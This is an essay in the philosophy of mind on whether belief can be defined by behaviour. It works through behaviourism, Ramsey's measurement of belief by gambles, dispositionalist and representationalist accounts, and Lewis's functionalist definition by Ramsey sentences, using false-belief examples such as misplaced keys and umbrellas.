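# Can belief be defined by behaviour, or only by its place in the explanation of action?

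## What the question is

In philosophy, a belief is the attitude "we have when we regard something as true" (Mandelbaum and Ballarini 2025, *Belief*). Most beliefs are mundane, such as the belief that there is a mug on the desk, and people can have them without thinking about them. People act on their beliefs, and some of their beliefs are false. Philosophers have disagreed since at least the 1920s about what believing consists in. Much of the disagreement is about whether a belief is just a way of behaving, an inner state that produces behaviour, or something we can define only by looking at how we explain why people do things.

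A woman wants to drive to work. Her keys are in the car, but she rummages in a kitchen drawer. The keys' location gives her no reason to do this. Still, her behaviour makes sense, and anyone watching would say that she thinks the keys are in the drawer.

A woman who thinks that her keys are in the drawer believes a proposition. Propositions are true or false, and they are what sentences express, so an English sentence and its German translation express the same one. According to the entry *Belief* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2006), most contemporary philosophers treat belief as one of several attitudes a person can take to a proposition. The woman's husband may hope that the keys are in the drawer while her son doubts it. The word "belief" can mean either the proposition or the woman's believing it, and Hunter warns in *The Nature of Believing* that it is easy to slide from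 one to the other. Strictly, "false" describes the proposition, and a person with a false belief is wrong because she believes a false proposition.

She also wants the keys. Desires are attitudes too, but they fail differently from beliefs. If the keys are not in the drawer, her belief that they are there is mistaken, but a desire for them to be there would only be unsatisfied.

The searcher believed that her keys were in the drawer before she opened it, and she may have believed it while she slept. Many philosophers therefore describe beliefs using dispositions, which are standing tendencies to do something in certain circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of Corina, who runs a six-minute mile. That is true of her even when she is in bed. The circumstances may never arise. If the searcher had taken the bus, she would still have believed that her keys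 were in the drawer, but no one would have seen any sign of it.

Opening the drawer does not establish that she has a false belief. Suppose she has no idea where the keys are and is searching the kitchen, starting with the nearest drawer. Her only belief about where they are is that they might be in there. Or suppose she knows the keys are in the left-hand drawer but opens the right-hand one by mistake while on the phone. Then everything she believes about the keys is true.

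To an observer, these cases look the same for a second or two, until she sees that the keys aren't there. If she didn't know where they were, she shrugs and tries her coat pockets. If she opened the wrong drawer by mistake, she mutters "not that one" and opens the drawer beside it. If she really thought the keys were there, she is surprised, takes everything out and perhaps looks again.

False beliefs can be about things other than location. Hunter's examples include a man who thinks that beans contain no protein and another who thinks that threatening harsh punishments helps students learn. Each man can reason well from his error and do exactly what he meant to do, so neither error is a slip.

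### Three answers

The three searches differ in what the woman does next, or would do. Behaviourism about belief is the view that believing something is just behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways that we can describe without mental terms. Believing that the keys are in the drawer would be a tendency to do things such as go to the drawer before driving and say "in the drawer" when someone asks. An imagined case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry shows the appeal of looking only at behaviour. Rudolfo, an alien of unknown constitution, steps out of a spacecraft, becomes a tax lawyer and follows football. It seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points, though we know almost nothing about what goes on in his head. People who aren't behaviourists can find this appealing too. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel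 identifies belief with a pattern of dispositions, but he includes dispositions to feel and to think, which a behaviourist has to leave out.

Functionalists define a mental state by its typical causes and its effects on behaviour and other mental states, so they treat behaviour as only an effect of belief. On this view, some state in the woman caused her to go to the drawer. It perhaps formed over the many evenings when she put the keys there, and it would also make her say "in the drawer" and combine with her other beliefs to produce new ones. The state could be made of anything that plays this role, just as a hard drive can be made of plastic or steel if it works. Rudolfo may well have beliefs on this view, but only if something in him plays the right role.

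Another approach starts by asking why she opened the drawer. One kind of answer, which philosophers call a reason explanation, shows what counted in favour of opening it, at least as she saw things. An account can be called explanation-first if it takes such explanations as basic and defines belief by its place in them. Hunter illustrates the difference with Tamar, who walks to Covent Garden because there is a tube station there. Her belief about the station is revealed by her walking there for that reason, and not by the walking alone, since she might have walked the same way to see a friend.

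The philosopher Rowland Stout has defended a more ambitious version. In *The teleological explanation of action*, Stout (1991) argues that the most basic explanation of an action cites reasons outside the agent's mind, and that we can attribute beliefs to people only because we can already explain actions in that way. In *Internalising Practical Reasons*, Stout (2004) considers a football referee who blows the final whistle after 85 minutes. To say that the referee believed 90 minutes had passed is to say that he was working on that assumption. Stout thinks of the belief as a fact about how the referee's process of acting was organised, rather than as one more thing that went into producing the whistle.

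Interpretationism falls between behaviourism and the explanation-first account. It holds that to have beliefs is to behave in a way that is best made sense of by attributing them. Interpretationists, like behaviourists, take behaviour as the evidence for belief. But they think behaviour matters because of the sense an interpreter can make of it, and an explanation-first account also starts from making sense of what someone does.

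### What a definition has to do

Mandelbaum and Ballarini's phrase identifies the subject, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because "regarding something as true" is nearly another name for believing it. The parties to the dispute want a more demanding definition, one that explains what makes it correct to say that the woman believes the keys are in the drawer, without using the notion of belief.

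The question is whether believing that the keys are in the drawer consists in being disposed to act as though they are, or whether that disposition is only an outward sign of the belief. This is different from asking how we can tell what someone believes, since everyone agrees that acting that way is decent evidence of the belief. Byrne's *Interpretivism* quotes a remark by the philosopher David Lewis that separates the two questions. Lewis's real question about a man's beliefs and desires was "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how anyone could find them out from other facts about him.

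The ban on using belief in the answer is easy to break without noticing. "She is disposed to look where she supposes the keys to be" breaks it, because "supposes" here means "believes". Byrne insists on a similar rule for the ideal interpreter, an imaginary observer whose verdicts are meant to settle what a person believes. If the interpreter starts with a list of that person's beliefs, her verdicts are bound to be right and the theory is trivial.

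Some positions may not even try to meet this standard. Hunter defines a believer as someone for whom a certain possibility can be a reason for acting, thinking or feeling as she does, and who is right if that possibility obtains. The definition applies to rational beings, and Hunter holds that being rational and being a believer go together. He therefore concedes that it begs the question for anyone who hoped to define belief in terms of something else, though he thinks that hope is misguided. Stout still has it. He wants an account of explanation that involves no inner mental states, so that he can then use it to say what attributing such states amounts to. I think this is a large difference between two views that otherwise sound alike, and only Stout's would count as a definition in the demanding sense.

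### Which explains which

Suppose everyone accepts that, given that the woman wants her keys and nothing else interferes, she believes they are in the drawer if and only if she is disposed to look there. This leaves open whether she has the belief because she has the disposition, or the disposition because she has the belief. Two theorists could disagree about this even if they agreed about who believes what in every case that ever comes up.

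The problem resembles one in Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because the acts are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. The list of pious acts is the same either way.

In *The Euthyphro Challenge in Metasemantics*, Luzon turns this into an argument against functionalist and interpretationist accounts of what fixes the content of a belief. In her example, Ella, an academic who has lost track of the day, sees on her desk the handout from today's lecture, realises that it must be Wednesday, and checks the schedule for the Wednesday talk. We would ordinarily say that she checks the schedule partly because she believes it is Wednesday. But on these accounts, Luzon argues, Ella believes it is Wednesday partly because she is in a state that disposes her to do things like checking the schedule. Luzon adds the principle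 that if one fact holds partly because of another, the second cannot hold partly because of the first. The two claims therefore cannot both be true, and she thinks we should reject the one made by the theories.

The principle about "because" is hard to deny for a single kind of "because", but a functionalist can reply that there are two kinds here. A liquid counts as poison because of what it tends to do to people who drink it, and a particular man died because he drank poison. Saying both is not circular. Luzon answers that on such a theory the inner state may well cause the action, but not in virtue of being a belief that it is Wednesday, much as the liquid's chemistry killed the man and not its counting as a poison. The real issue between them seems to me to be whether that is a serious loss, and I don't think the principle settles it.

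Interpretationists can avoid Luzon's argument in a different way. As Byrne formulates their view, a person believes something if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would be disposed to attribute that belief to her, and he sees no obvious motivation for treating either side of this statement as more basic. Luzon's argument does not apply to a theory that makes no "because" claim. But such a theory does not say what makes it true that a person believes something, so it no longer offers a definition of the kind at issue.

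An explanation-first account seems to face the same worry, since it too defines belief by its place in explanation. Stout's treatment of the referee may help. If the belief is a fact about how the referee's acting was organised, rather than an item that goes into it, there is less reason to say that the belief explains the action in the way Luzon's argument needs.

### Why false belief is the hard case

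If the keys had been in the drawer when the woman went to fetch them, we could have explained why she opened it by saying that the keys were there. This explanation does not mention her mind, yet it gives a reason to open the drawer. If people were never wrong, we could predict most of what they do from how things are and what they want, and it would be hard to see what talk of belief added.

If the keys were in the car, we can't say that she opened the drawer because the keys were in it. Nor can we say that she opened it because they were in the car, since that was a reason not to look in the drawer. So we say that she opened it because she *thought* they were there. Perhaps her belief explains her action in both cases, and we can leave it unmentioned when it is true. Or perhaps the fact explains her action when the keys are in the drawer, and we bring in belief only when they aren't. Philosophers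 disagree about this. Butterfill's *Two kinds of purposive action* lists Millikan and Stout among those who explain actions by facts, and Davidson and Velleman among those who explain them by mental states.

Error also separates three things that can coincide when a belief is true: what favours an action, what the agent has in view and what explains the action. When someone takes an umbrella because it is raining, and it is, the rain can be all three. The entry *Reasons for Action* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2016) uses the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he falsely believes that she has been unfaithful. Even if infidelity could be a reason for murder, there was none here to favour the killing. Othello had her supposed infidelity in view, and the fact that he believed in it explains the killing.

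A definition of belief has to allow that the woman's search makes sense and also that it is a mistake. Stout's example of the referee shows how easily an account can fail to allow for the mistake. Referees are supposed to blow the whistle when 90 minutes have passed. If the rule were instead to blow it whenever they believe that 90 minutes have passed, a referee who believed this after 85 minutes and stopped the game would have followed the rule perfectly.

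The woman's false belief that the keys are in the drawer raises different problems for the three positions. An explanation-first account faces an immediate difficulty, because it has to explain her search by something that is not so, and what is not so cannot explain anything. A functionalist has to say what makes a state the belief that the keys are in the drawer when there were no keys in the drawer to cause it. Behaviourism seems at first to have the least difficulty, since the woman goes to the drawer in the same way whether or not the keys are there.

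## The umbrella left at home: defining belief by behaviour

A behavioural definition of belief easily allows for error, because it doesn't mention whether the belief is true. A motorist on a hot day may think that the road ahead is flooded, and realise a second or two later that he has seen a mirage. The philosopher H. H. Price gives this example in *The Dispositional Analysis*, one of his Gifford Lectures, to show how short-lived a belief can be. For that second or two the motorist is ready to brake, just as he would be for real water. If believing is only a readiness of this kind, the dry road is enough to make his belief false.

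The idea is older than behaviourism. Engel (2005), in *Beliefs as disposition to act*, discusses versions of it in the Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain and the American pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce. Peirce described belief as a mostly unconscious habit of mind that lasts until a surprise begins to break it up. Engel stresses that such a habit consists of possible rather than actual behaviour.

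### Acting as if it were so

R. B. Braithwaite gave an early version of the definition in "The Nature of Believing" (1932–33). As Price reads him, Braithwaite held that a person is believing a proposition when she has it in mind and is disposed to act as if it were true. He also allowed that people sometimes have feelings of belief, at least when they are not fully convinced. Price prefers to examine a purer version without these concessions, on which believing a proposition is just being disposed to act as if it were true, provided the person sometimes thinks of it. Price needs the proviso because people acted for ages as if a diet rich in vitamins were good for them, but they couldn't have believed this before anyone had the concept of a vitamin.

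Ruth Barcan Marcus revived the approach in "Some Revisionary Proposals about Belief and Believing" (1990). On her definition, someone believes that a state of affairs obtains if, given their desires, needs and circumstances, they are disposed to act as if it obtains, whether or not it does. Marcus did not want belief to depend on assent to sentences, partly because she thought that animals without language have beliefs. Her definition explicitly allows for false beliefs, but it mentions the believer's desires, which a strict behaviourist can't do.

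Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) is the book most often associated with behaviourism about the mind. Readers usually take Ryle to have wanted to turn all talk of beliefs into talk of outward behaviour. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, thinks Ryle's position was less clear. In Ryle's example, to believe that the ice is dangerously thin is to tell oneself and others so and to object when people deny it, but also to skate warily, to shudder and to imagine disasters. A bystander cannot see someone imagining a disaster. Elsewhere Ryle mentions "silent colloquies" that nobody else could overhear, and tunes that run through a person's head. Stuart Hampshire, an early critic, found an "ambiguity of purpose" in Ryle on this point.

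Ryle was attacking the picture of the mind as a ghost inside a machine, on which a belief is something hidden behind the wary skating. He could do so without promising to describe the skater in purely physical terms, and his own list is full of mental words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that he didn't think a disposition causes the behaviour that manifests it. The best-known objection to behavioural definitions is strongest against someone who promises a purely physical description.

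### The circle

The entry traces this objection to Roderick Chisholm, who published it in 1957. Peter Geach raised a similar objection to Ryle in *Mental Acts* the same year.

Suppose we say that a woman believes it will rain if and only if she is disposed to take an umbrella when she goes out. Some people like getting wet, so we have to add "if she wants to stay dry". She may want to stay dry but think that umbrellas are useless in a high wind, so we also have to add "and believes that an umbrella will keep her dry". The definition now mentions a desire and another belief, which a behaviourist must also define by behaviour. But wanting to stay dry leads someone to take an umbrella only if she believes that it will rain, which is the belief we set out to define. Believing that umbrellas work leads her to take one only if she expects rain and wants to stay dry. Each definition depends on the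 others, so none can be completed first.

A longer list of rainy-day behaviour doesn't help, because with a suitable desire almost any behaviour can go with almost any belief. Geach's example is Samuel Johnson, who stood in the market place at Uttoxeter as a penance for having once disobeyed his father. Geach imagines him standing there bareheaded, waiting for a shower to start. Johnson would have left an umbrella at home *because* he believed that it would rain, and a passer-by who didn't know that he wished to do penance could not have recognised from this that he expected rain. In Chisholm's example, as Schwitzgebel reports it, a man called Geronimo believes that his aunt will arrive at the railway terminal in twenty-five minutes. He is disposed to go there only if he wants to pick her up and isn't too confused about the way.

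Price shows that the phrase "as if it were true" doesn't rescue the definition, even though it covers every case without a list. If acting as if it will rain means acting like someone who believes that it will rain, the definition is circular. If it means doing what would be sensible supposing it will rain, then most beliefs make no difference to most of what people do. Price has long believed that Vladivostok is a large town, and he would have done exactly the same things if it had been a tiny village. So we should restrict the definition to situations where the proposition matters to what the person is doing and she realises that it matters. Price imagines a man who firmly believes that toadstools are poisonous but eats one for breakfast, having taken it for a mushroom. He acts as if toadstools were harmless because he doesn't realise that his belief about them matters to what he is doing.

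This man also shows that a behavioural definition accounts for error less well than it seemed to. He has clearly made a mistake, but eating what is on the plate fits both someone who believes that toadstools are safe and someone who believes that this is a mushroom. To say which false belief he has, we need to know what else he believes.

In another of Price's cases, it is uncertain whether there is a false belief at all. A man who says that coal gas explodes when mixed with air smells something odd in his cellar, goes in and lights a match. He may not believe what he says about coal gas, or he may have a heavy cold and not recognise the smell. But he may also want the insurance money, in which case he has made no mistake, or he may have panicked. Price thinks that a man who loses his head still has the belief but fails to act on it. This seems right, because we talk of people losing their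 heads on the grounds that they sometimes do things they know to be stupid.

Braithwaite had already seen that purposes matter, and spoke of the agent's "needs". If needs are what the body requires, Johnson's penance doesn't count as one. If they are whatever the agent is after, they are the same as desires.

Price thinks he can remove the circularity with a suggestion he finds in Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician at Cambridge in the 1920s. On this view, someone believes a proposition when she has it in her stock of premises and is disposed to use it in working out what to do. It need never be the only premise she uses. Someone who expects a crowded bus may leave early, cycle or get a lift from a passing motorist, depending on her other premises.

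This is a better account of how beliefs work together, and it no longer assigns a particular kind of behaviour to each belief. But it gives up on defining belief by behaviour that we can describe without mental terms. Reasoning is mental, and using a proposition as a premise in deciding what to do is very close to taking it to be true. Someone can also use a premise she doesn't accept, to see where it leads, and the definition has to exclude this case without saying that she doesn't *believe* the premise.

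### Three women and the rain

Suppose that we measure how much a person minds things on a scale where carrying an umbrella counts as 1, and that an umbrella keeps her completely dry. She will carry it if the probability she gives to rain, multiplied by how much she would mind getting wet, is more than 1.

| | Probability she gives to rain | Loss from getting wet | Expected loss without umbrella | What she does |
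|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 | takes it |
| Bea | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | takes it |
| Clara | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | leaves it |

Anna thinks it probably won't rain, but she is wearing suede shoes. Bea is fairly sure it will rain, but doesn't much mind getting wet. Both carry umbrellas. If umbrellas became heavier, both would stop carrying them at the same weight, so we could watch them make this choice at every possible weight without finding any difference between them. Clara is the most confident of the three that it will rain, but she leaves her umbrella at home.

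If the day turns out dry, Bea expected rain that didn't come, and Anna was right to think rain unlikely. What they did with their umbrellas doesn't show this difference.

Ramsey proposed an answer to this kind of problem in "Truth and Probability", written in 1926. He suggested working out a person's beliefs and desires together from a much larger set of preferences, including preferences between gambles.

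He begins with a proposition that the person doesn't care about for its own sake, such as that a coin will land heads. Suppose that Anna prefers cake to bread. We offer her a choice between two gambles, one that gives her cake on heads and bread on tails, and another that gives her bread on heads and cake on tails. She doesn't mind which she gets. If she had thought one side of the coin more likely, she would have chosen the gamble that gives her cake on that side. So she gives heads a probability of one half, and we have found this out without knowing how much she likes cake.

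We can then use the coin to measure her desires. If she is indifferent between having a sandwich for certain and tossing the coin for cake or bread, she values the sandwich halfway between the other two. With enough such comparisons, we can put everything she cares about on a single scale.

Finally, we use the scale to measure her other beliefs. Suppose she is indifferent between something worth *a* for certain and a ticket that pays *b* if it rains and *c* if it doesn't. Then the probability she gives to rain is

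(*a* − *c*) / (*b* − *c*).

Suppose the ticket wins a prize worth 10 if it rains and nothing otherwise. Anna would swap it for something worth 2, so her probability of rain is 0.2. Bea would want something worth 8, so hers is 0.8. As we already know, each would give up as much as 1.2 rather than go out without an umbrella. Dividing 1.2 by 0.2 gives 6 as Anna's loss from getting wet, and dividing it by 0.8 gives 1.5 as Bea's. We can work out both numbers from this wider set of preferences, but not from their choices about umbrellas alone.

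The method relies on several assumptions. Anna must choose whatever has the highest expected value by her own estimate, or we can't work out her probabilities from her choices. She must have definite preferences about a vast number of gambles that nobody will ever offer her. The prize must also be worth the same to her whether or not it rains. Suppose the prize is a picnic, worth 10 on a dry day and 5 on a wet one, and Bea gets it only if it rains. If she gives rain a probability of 0.8, she values the ticket at 0.8 × 5 = 4. If we ignore the effect of rain on the picnic's value and divide by 10, we wrongly conclude that she gives rain a probability of 0.4.

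The assumption that matters most for a definition is that Anna believes the offers. If she thinks we won't pay, we learn nothing about her by offering a ticket that pays out if it rains. Ramsey acknowledged this by imagining an experimenter who had the powers of the Almighty and could persuade the subject that he had them. But persuading someone means giving her a belief, so the experiment already presupposes belief. Preferring one thing to another is also a mental attitude, and if we replace preferences with bare choices, we have to ask what Anna thought she was choosing between. Ramsey, who elsewhere tied the truth of beliefs to the success of actions, wanted a way to measure belief. His method shows that a rational person's preferences can fix her beliefs and desires together, but not that we can say what belief is without using mental terms. David Lewis later tried to avoid this circularity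 with a functionalist proposal, which defines mental states all at once by their causal roles.

### Beliefs that don't show

People can also believe things without behaving accordingly. The encyclopedia entry's examples include a person who has recently become paralysed, a Muscovite in 1937 who believes that Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet, and an American who never travels and believes that there is at least one church in Nice.

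The American is the easiest case for a behaviourist. He would look for a church if he ever went to Nice and wanted to find one, and he can have that disposition without ever acting on it. Price uses such cases to raise a different objection. He believes, on the authority of geologists, that a land bridge once joined Britain to the Continent, and he has never had occasion to act on this belief. If believing it were just a disposition to act, neither he nor anyone else would have good evidence that he believes it, yet he is quite sure that he does.

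The Muscovite is disposed to praise the purges if someone asks him about them, and so is his loyal neighbour. A behaviourist can say that the Muscovite, unlike his neighbour, would speak out if it were safe. But he would speak out only if he *thought* it was safe and cared about speaking, so the definition is circular again. The paralysed person raises a different problem. If she believes that it will rain, we can say that she would take an umbrella if her paralysis healed. But this describes what she would do in a different physical condition, and we wouldn't call a stone soluble just because it would dissolve if we first changed its chemistry.

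According to the encyclopedia entry, critics may be wrong to demand an exact statement of when a disposition will show itself, since even laws in physics often hold only when other things are equal. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants a complete list of exceptions, but the behaviourist still needs a way to describe the Muscovite's silence as an exception without mentioning what the Muscovite believes.

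### Adding thoughts and feelings

Schwitzgebel replies to these problems by including the dispositions to think and feel that a behaviourist leaves out. His account uses the idea of a stereotype, the cluster of properties we tend to associate with something. The stereotype of a hot-tempered person includes being quick to anger and slow to cool off after a fight, and someone is hot-tempered if she fits it well enough. On this account, believing something is nothing more than matching the stereotype of dispositions for believing it, to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects.

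Schwitzgebel's example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Some of the dispositions are behavioural, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer. Others are dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as saying silently to oneself that the beer is there, or feeling surprise if the fridge is empty. Still others are cognitive, such as concluding that there is beer in the house. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for the belief. Price, in his Gifford Lectures, had also counted feelings of surprise, doubt and confidence as part of the disposition of believing, but Schwitzgebel makes experience central to his account.

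Because of what he says to himself and the disapproval he feels, the Muscovite now counts as believing that the purges are wrong. The paralysed person can still expect rain and feel surprised when the sun comes out. Schwitzgebel treats Galen Strawson's "weather watchers" the same way. These are imaginary creatures who have beliefs about the weather but are built unable to act on them.

Schwitzgebel also excuses some failures to do what the stereotype would lead us to expect. Joe may believe there is beer in his fridge but deny it to a guest because he is stingy, or because speaking would set off a bomb. These failures don't count against his having the belief, because we expect him to fit the stereotype again once the guest or the bomb has gone. If Joe sincerely says there is no beer and nothing of this kind explains it, we expect him to depart from the stereotype in other ways too. Schwitzgebel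 doubts there is a general rule for telling excused failures from the rest, and he leaves this to practised judgement.

This reply gives up the behaviourist's original ambition. Schwitzgebel grants Chisholm's point that no analysis will replace talk of belief with talk of something else. He appeals to other beliefs when he describes the dispositions for a given belief, and says that this would be circular only if he wanted to eliminate belief from the description entirely. He wants to know when we can say that a particular person believes a particular thing. According to the encyclopedia entry, an account like this gives little help to philosophers who hoped to use a theory of belief to show that the mind is physical.

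It is also unclear whether the account tells us what belief is. The relevant stereotype is the cluster of dispositions that *we* associate with believing that there is beer in the fridge, so we need some grasp of belief before we can pick out the right cluster. Schwitzgebel (2013) is more explicit about this in *A dispositional approach to attitudes*, where he says that having an attitude is mainly a matter of being apt to interact with the world in ways that ordinary people would regard as characteristic of having it. This may well describe accurately how we attribute beliefs, but it doesn't define belief without using the notion of belief.

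### The case for something underneath

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, object that Schwitzgebel's account does not explain why people have the dispositions they do. They are representationalists, meaning they take a belief to be a relation to a mental representation, something like a sentence stored in the mind. On their view, these representations interact with one another and cause behaviour.

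They also argue that a disposition can't cause behaviour by itself. Something has to hit a fragile glass before it breaks, and some mental event has to set off a disposition to go to the fridge before it produces a trip there. The dispositionalist could say that the real cause is whatever state underlies the disposition. But they think that nobody will find a kind of brain state that corresponds to a given belief, and that if the underlying state is a mental representation, the dispositionalist has conceded the argument.

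Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also describe an experiment in which people sorted playing cards. People told to make a pile of spades and clubs were faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to make a pile of cards that were not diamonds and not hearts, though the two piles contain the same cards. They say the second group was slower because their belief about the task contained negations, which take time to process. A dispositionalist can correctly say that one group was disposed to sort quickly and the other slowly, but this only restates the result.

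The argument most relevant to error is that beliefs can be true or false, and it is hard to see how a disposition could be either. The solubility of salt isn't true or false. But strictly, it is the proposition that is false, and a dispositionalist can say that someone has a false belief when she fits the stereotype for believing a proposition that isn't true. This is enough to say when a belief is false, but it doesn't explain why a given bundle of dispositions should go with the proposition that there is beer in the fridge rather than some other. Schwitzgebel leaves that to our habits of association.

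These arguments show that a list of dispositions doesn't explain behaviour, and they make it plausible that representations are part of the explanation, but they don't show that beliefs *are* those representations. Chemistry explains why salt dissolves in water, yet being soluble is still just being apt to dissolve. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that in any field open to science, we should take the subject to be whatever does the explaining. If we accept that principle, the case for representations is strong. But someone who thinks that "belief" is a word for the pattern, like "soluble", has no obvious reason to accept it.

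### When words and acts disagree

The two sides disagree about people who say one thing and do another. Such people are also a problem for the simple behavioural view, though they seem at first to support it. Price describes a man who says that nobody can do a good day's work without a good night's sleep, yet regularly sits up playing bridge before a heavy day. We tend to say that he doesn't really believe it, because we give his acts more weight than his words. But speaking is also an act, and if it counts, the man acts both as if the proposition were true and as if it were false. Some philosophers suggest counting only spontaneous, unguarded speech. Price answers that we usually decide whether speech is unguarded by asking whether it matches what the speaker really believes.

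Schwitzgebel's example is Geraldine, whose teenage son Adam smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies this to her friends and deplores a friend's parenting because his daughter uses drugs. Yet she is afraid and suspicious when Adam comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes. Albahari (2013), in *Alief or belief?*, lists five verdicts that philosophers give on such cases, which differ about whether Geraldine is mistaken. She has a false belief about Adam if her sincere judgement determines what she believes. If her fear and suspicion determine it instead, she is right about Adam but mistaken about herself. She may also switch between the two beliefs during the day, or hold both at once, so that one of them is always false. Or she may be somewhere in between believing that he smokes and not believing it.

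Schwitzgebel takes the last view. Geraldine is quite confident at lunch and quite confident of the opposite at two in the morning, so she isn't simply unsure, as she might be about a coin toss. He thinks that once we have described all her dispositions, there is no further fact about what she really believes.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that she has both beliefs, even while she is at work and not thinking about Adam. She stores them separately, so she can draw on one when she talks to her friends and on the other when Adam comes in late. They borrow a real example of separate storage from David Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street and a nearby railway were parallel, and also that one ran north–south and the other east–west. They also think they can explain why she is so hard on her friend. The subject of teenagers and drugs brings both of her beliefs to mind, the conflict is unpleasant,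 and she relieves it by condemning someone else.

They cite a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith as evidence for this mechanism. The experimenters had people do a very boring task, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell others that it was fun. The people who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable. The usual interpretation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, while those paid $1 lacked such a reason and eased their discomfort by coming to believe what they had said. This is good evidence that beliefs change in ways that the ordinary stereotype doesn't predict. It is weaker evidence about Geraldine, who is imaginary, and it doesn't test whether people store conflicting beliefs in separate places. Lewis, whom Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum count among the dispositionalists, also accepted that a person's beliefs can be fragmented.

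Schwitzgebel replies in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* that representationalists commit themselves to far more detail about the mind than they can support. One of his objections is that they can't say which stored representations cause a given piece of behaviour. When Geraldine waits up for Adam, the cause might be a representation that he smokes, that he is in trouble, or that bloodshot eyes are a bad sign. He had earlier raised a similar worry about what a person has stored. Someone who believes that there are eight planets presumably also believes that there are fewer than 127, but it is odd to suppose that she has a separate record of this. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think whether she does is an empirical question, because people should, other things being equal, be quicker to confirm what they have stored than what they have to work out.

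Others doubt that one verdict will fit every case. Albahari compares two visitors to a glass walkway high above the ground, both of whom say that it is safe. One hesitates and then steps onto it, while the other, who has a phobia, won't. Albahari says that both believe it is safe, but that the phobic visitor also believes that it isn't, while the first only has an automatic reaction to the drop. Jenson (2015), in *The Belief Illusion*, draws a more drastic conclusion from psychological studies in which people's reports and actions point to different beliefs. He argues that we should doubt that something exists when independent ways of measuring it give wildly different results, and that cognitive science should therefore stop using the category of belief.

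Jenson's conclusion is too strong for everyday cases. The motorist's braking fits what he says about the water and his surprise when it disappears. Geraldine's case is harder, and a behavioural definition has no good way of deciding it. Schwitzgebel can describe her accurately without saying that she is mistaken, and he thinks the description is complete. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think it leaves out the cause of her behaviour, which they take to be her beliefs.

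## Lewis's detective story: defining mental states together by their causal roles

The circularity that defeats behavioural definitions arises when we define mental states one at a time. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, proposes defining them all together, and introduces the method with a detective story about a murder.

A detective gathers everyone in the drawing room of a country house and explains how Mr. Body died. X, Y and Z plotted to kill him. X had been his partner in the Ugandan gold fields years before. On Tuesday night, Y set a time bomb in the attic. X later handed Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and fired at Body through the French windows just as the bomb went off. The detective doesn't say who X, Y and Z are, and the names meant nothing before he started. Yet his listeners come to understand them, because "X" means whoever did the things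 that X does in the story.

X's role involves Z, who took the pipe from him, and Z's role involves X. The listeners can still identify them, because they only have to find three people who together fit the whole story. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard fit it and no other three people do, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. Lewis stresses that the listeners deduce these identities rather than adopting them for the sake of simplicity.

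If nobody fits the story, the names refer to nobody. Lewis thinks the same is true if two different trios fit it, because then no single person is *the* one who played X's part. But he tolerates small mistakes. If the story has the time wrong and Y actually went to the attic at 11:37, the names refer to the three people who come closest to fitting, as long as they come close enough and no other trio fits equally well.

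Lewis suggests that we treat everyday psychology as a story of this kind. It consists of platitudes about what causes mental states and what mental states cause. Everyone knows these platitudes and knows that everyone else knows them. Most of them need to be true, but not all. Words such as "belief" and "desire" work like "X" and "Y" in the detective story, while words we can understand without them, such as "rain" and "cause", work like "attic" and "lead pipe".

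### Three sentences about rain

A toy version of everyday psychology might contain just three sentences:

1. Rain in front of a person's open eyes tends to cause a visual experience of rain, which tends to cause the belief that it is raining.
2. A soaking tends to cause the desire to stay dry.
3. The belief that it is raining and the desire to stay dry together tend to cause a person to take an umbrella when she goes out.

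The detective could have begun his story with "There are three people such that…" and used no names. We can do the same here by replacing the experience, the belief and the desire with variables. Philosophers call the result a Ramsey sentence, after the same Frank Ramsey who measured beliefs with gambles. If the arrow means "tends to cause", it is:

∃*x* ∃*y* ∃*z* [(rain before her open eyes → *x*) & (*x* → *y*) & (a soaking → *z*) & (*y* with *z* → taking an umbrella)]

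In words, there are three states, *x*, *y* and *z*. Rain before a person's eyes tends to cause *x*, which tends to cause *y*. Getting soaked tends to cause *z*, and *y* and *z* together tend to make her take an umbrella. If exactly one trio of states fits this description, we can say that she believes that it is raining if and only if she is in *y*, and wants to stay dry if and only if she is in *z*.

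These definitions contain no mental words, so they aren't circular. The definition of the belief still mentions the desire, but only as a state that soakings cause and that, together with *y*, leads people to take umbrellas. It is like finding two numbers from the equations *a* + *b* = 10 and *a* − *b* = 4. We can't work out *a* from the first equation without knowing *b*, or *b* without knowing *a*, but the two equations together give *a* = 7 and *b* = 3.

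The method can also handle Geach's example of Samuel Johnson, who stands bareheaded in the rain as a penance. We add a fourth variable for the wish to do penance, and a sentence according to which this wish and the belief that it is raining together tend to keep a person standing in the open. State *y* now leads to umbrellas when it occurs with one desire and to wet hair with another, so we no longer need to match the belief to a single kind of behaviour.

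The toy theory is too simple. Rain also tends to make people believe that the sky is overcast, and someone who believes this and wants to stay dry will often take an umbrella. So this belief fits the description of *y* too, which means that two trios satisfy the definition, and by Lewis's rule it fails. We could rule out the belief about the sky by adding that *y* tends to make people say "It's raining", but we would need a great many such additions.

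Lewis treats believing as a single relation between people and propositions, much as temperature relates objects to numbers. We therefore don't need a separate set of platitudes for each belief. One platitude, such as that people tend to believe what they see to be so, can cover all propositions.

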